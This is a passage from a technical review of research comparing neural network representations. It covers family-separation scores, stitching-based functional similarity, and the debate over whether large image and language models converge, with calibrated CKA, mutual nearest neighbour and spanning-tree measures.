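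Wu and colleagues instead judged measures by how well they separate families of image networks. They subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within them, then divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95 and CKA 3.91, while PWCCA scored 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. RSA had not stood out in ReSi, so a measure that separates families well need not predict behaviour well.

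Wu and colleagues also merged seven measures into one and raised the score to 12.42. This score is hard to compare with the others because the merging procedure repeatedly strengthens the links between each network and its five closest neighbours, which sharpens clusters whether or not merging adds information.

### When similar representations imply similar behaviour

Ding and colleagues and ReSi tested whether similarity correlates with behaviour. Almudévar and Ortega study when one guarantees the other. They build on *usable information*, the information that a limited class of predictors, such as linear maps, can extract from a representation.

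To measure functional similarity, they use *stitching*. They train a simple map from a layer of network A to a layer of network B, feed its output into the rest of B, and divide the resulting accuracy by B's normal accuracy. They repeat this in the other direction and keep the lower ratio. They test both directions because A's layer may contain all the information the rest of B uses, while B's layer lacks some that the rest of A uses. In their experiments, the two ratios often differed.

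To measure representational similarity, they fit a map from each layer to the other, compute the share of variance each map explains, and again keep the lower value. A more flexible class of maps can only raise this score.

Almudévar and Ortega trained or collected 58 image networks and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. In fully connected networks, the standard scores followed the variance explained by a rotation with uniform scaling, with an R² (squared correlation) of 0.94 for CKA, 0.91 for RSA and 0.65 for SVCCA. As representational similarity approached 1, nearly all stitched networks kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy when stitched, because a task needs only part of what a representation contains.

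High representational similarity is therefore sufficient for similar behaviour but not necessary, though the proof of sufficiency requires each layer to reproduce the other perfectly. A map that explains 98% of the variance can still lose important information, such as the language of a text in the models Holmström and colleagues studied. The experiments don't rule this out, since they covered only supervised image classifiers and no transformers.

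Which information is necessary also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained to recognise 100 classes of image and tested them on 20 broader classes. Functional similarity was almost always at least as high on the broader task, because two networks that classify an image as different kinds of tree can still both classify it as a tree.

### Are large networks converging?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks grow more alike as they scale, but whether they appear to do so depends on the choice of similarity measure. Huh and colleagues attributed the proposed convergence to common factors such as training data, scale and training objectives. As evidence of convergence, they reported that image networks and language models become more similar as the models improve, both with measures that compare all pairs of inputs and with a measure of shared neighbours.

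The neighbour measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both networks and averages the share they have in common:

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the two lists for input i. If the networks share two of ten neighbours on average, the score is 0.2. For unrelated networks it averages k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Unlike the chance level of CKA, this does not depend on the width of the layers.

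But shared hubs can raise the score. An input that appears in every list in both networks adds 0.1 when k is 10, even though its presence gives no specific information about any other input. Calibration does not remove this increase, because shuffling also breaks the match between the hubs.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and captions, 12 language models and 17 image networks, which makes 204 pairs of models. The widest layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Like Huh and colleagues, they took the best match over all layers. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the ranking of the language models by ability:

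| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that most of the apparent global convergence arose because wider and deeper models have higher chance scores. They instead propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They call this a refinement of the original hypothesis rather than a refutation, because full convergence would imply shared neighbourhoods but not the reverse. Comparisons of language models with video networks showed the same pattern.

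This is strong evidence that the raw trend in CKA is unreliable, but weaker evidence that global structure does not converge. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much lower than before but not zero. Calibration also leaves CKA's weighting unchanged, so the result mainly concerns the directions with the most variance.

Gröger and colleagues also found that CKA with a narrow RBF kernel showed no similarity after calibration, and they concluded that networks do not agree on the distances between neighbours. The test can't show whether networks agree on these distances if the kernel is so narrow that both Gram matrices are close to the identity. Shuffling then changes almost nothing, so the calibrated score is near zero whatever the networks share.

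### Neighbours or distances?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), Junwon You and colleagues challenge the local interpretation. They point out that mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and compares only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Comparing results from the two measures therefore can't show which difference matters.

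To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. A *minimum spanning tree* connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the lowest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees, which would be about 2/n for unrelated networks. The score was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968.

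They then added a requirement that distances agree. Each shared neighbour or link counts for exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. A smaller t makes the requirement stricter. The last two columns show how much of the original calibrated score remained:

| t | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
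|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any requirement of this kind lowers the score, so it is more informative that the score's rise with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, at both scales. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

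The claim about distances has better support than the narrow kernel gave it, though how much better depends on the precision we require. The percentages in the table are roughly what we would get if the lengths of shared links typically differed by about 15%. When distances have little contrast, 15% can be most of the difference between the distance to a near neighbour and the distance to a random point.

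The evidence for global convergence is less convincing. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. This alone would produce a high correlation with mutual nearest neighbours. The result would be stronger if it also held for the remaining links, which join separate groups.

Even neighbour scores depend on how we describe the features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap was typically higher between features extracted by sparse autoencoders than between the original vectors, especially when one network handled images and the other text. Huh and colleagues had found that image networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures seemed unusually different from other networks. Most of that gap disappeared with the sparse features, so a low score between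 the original vectors does not show that two networks have learned different things.
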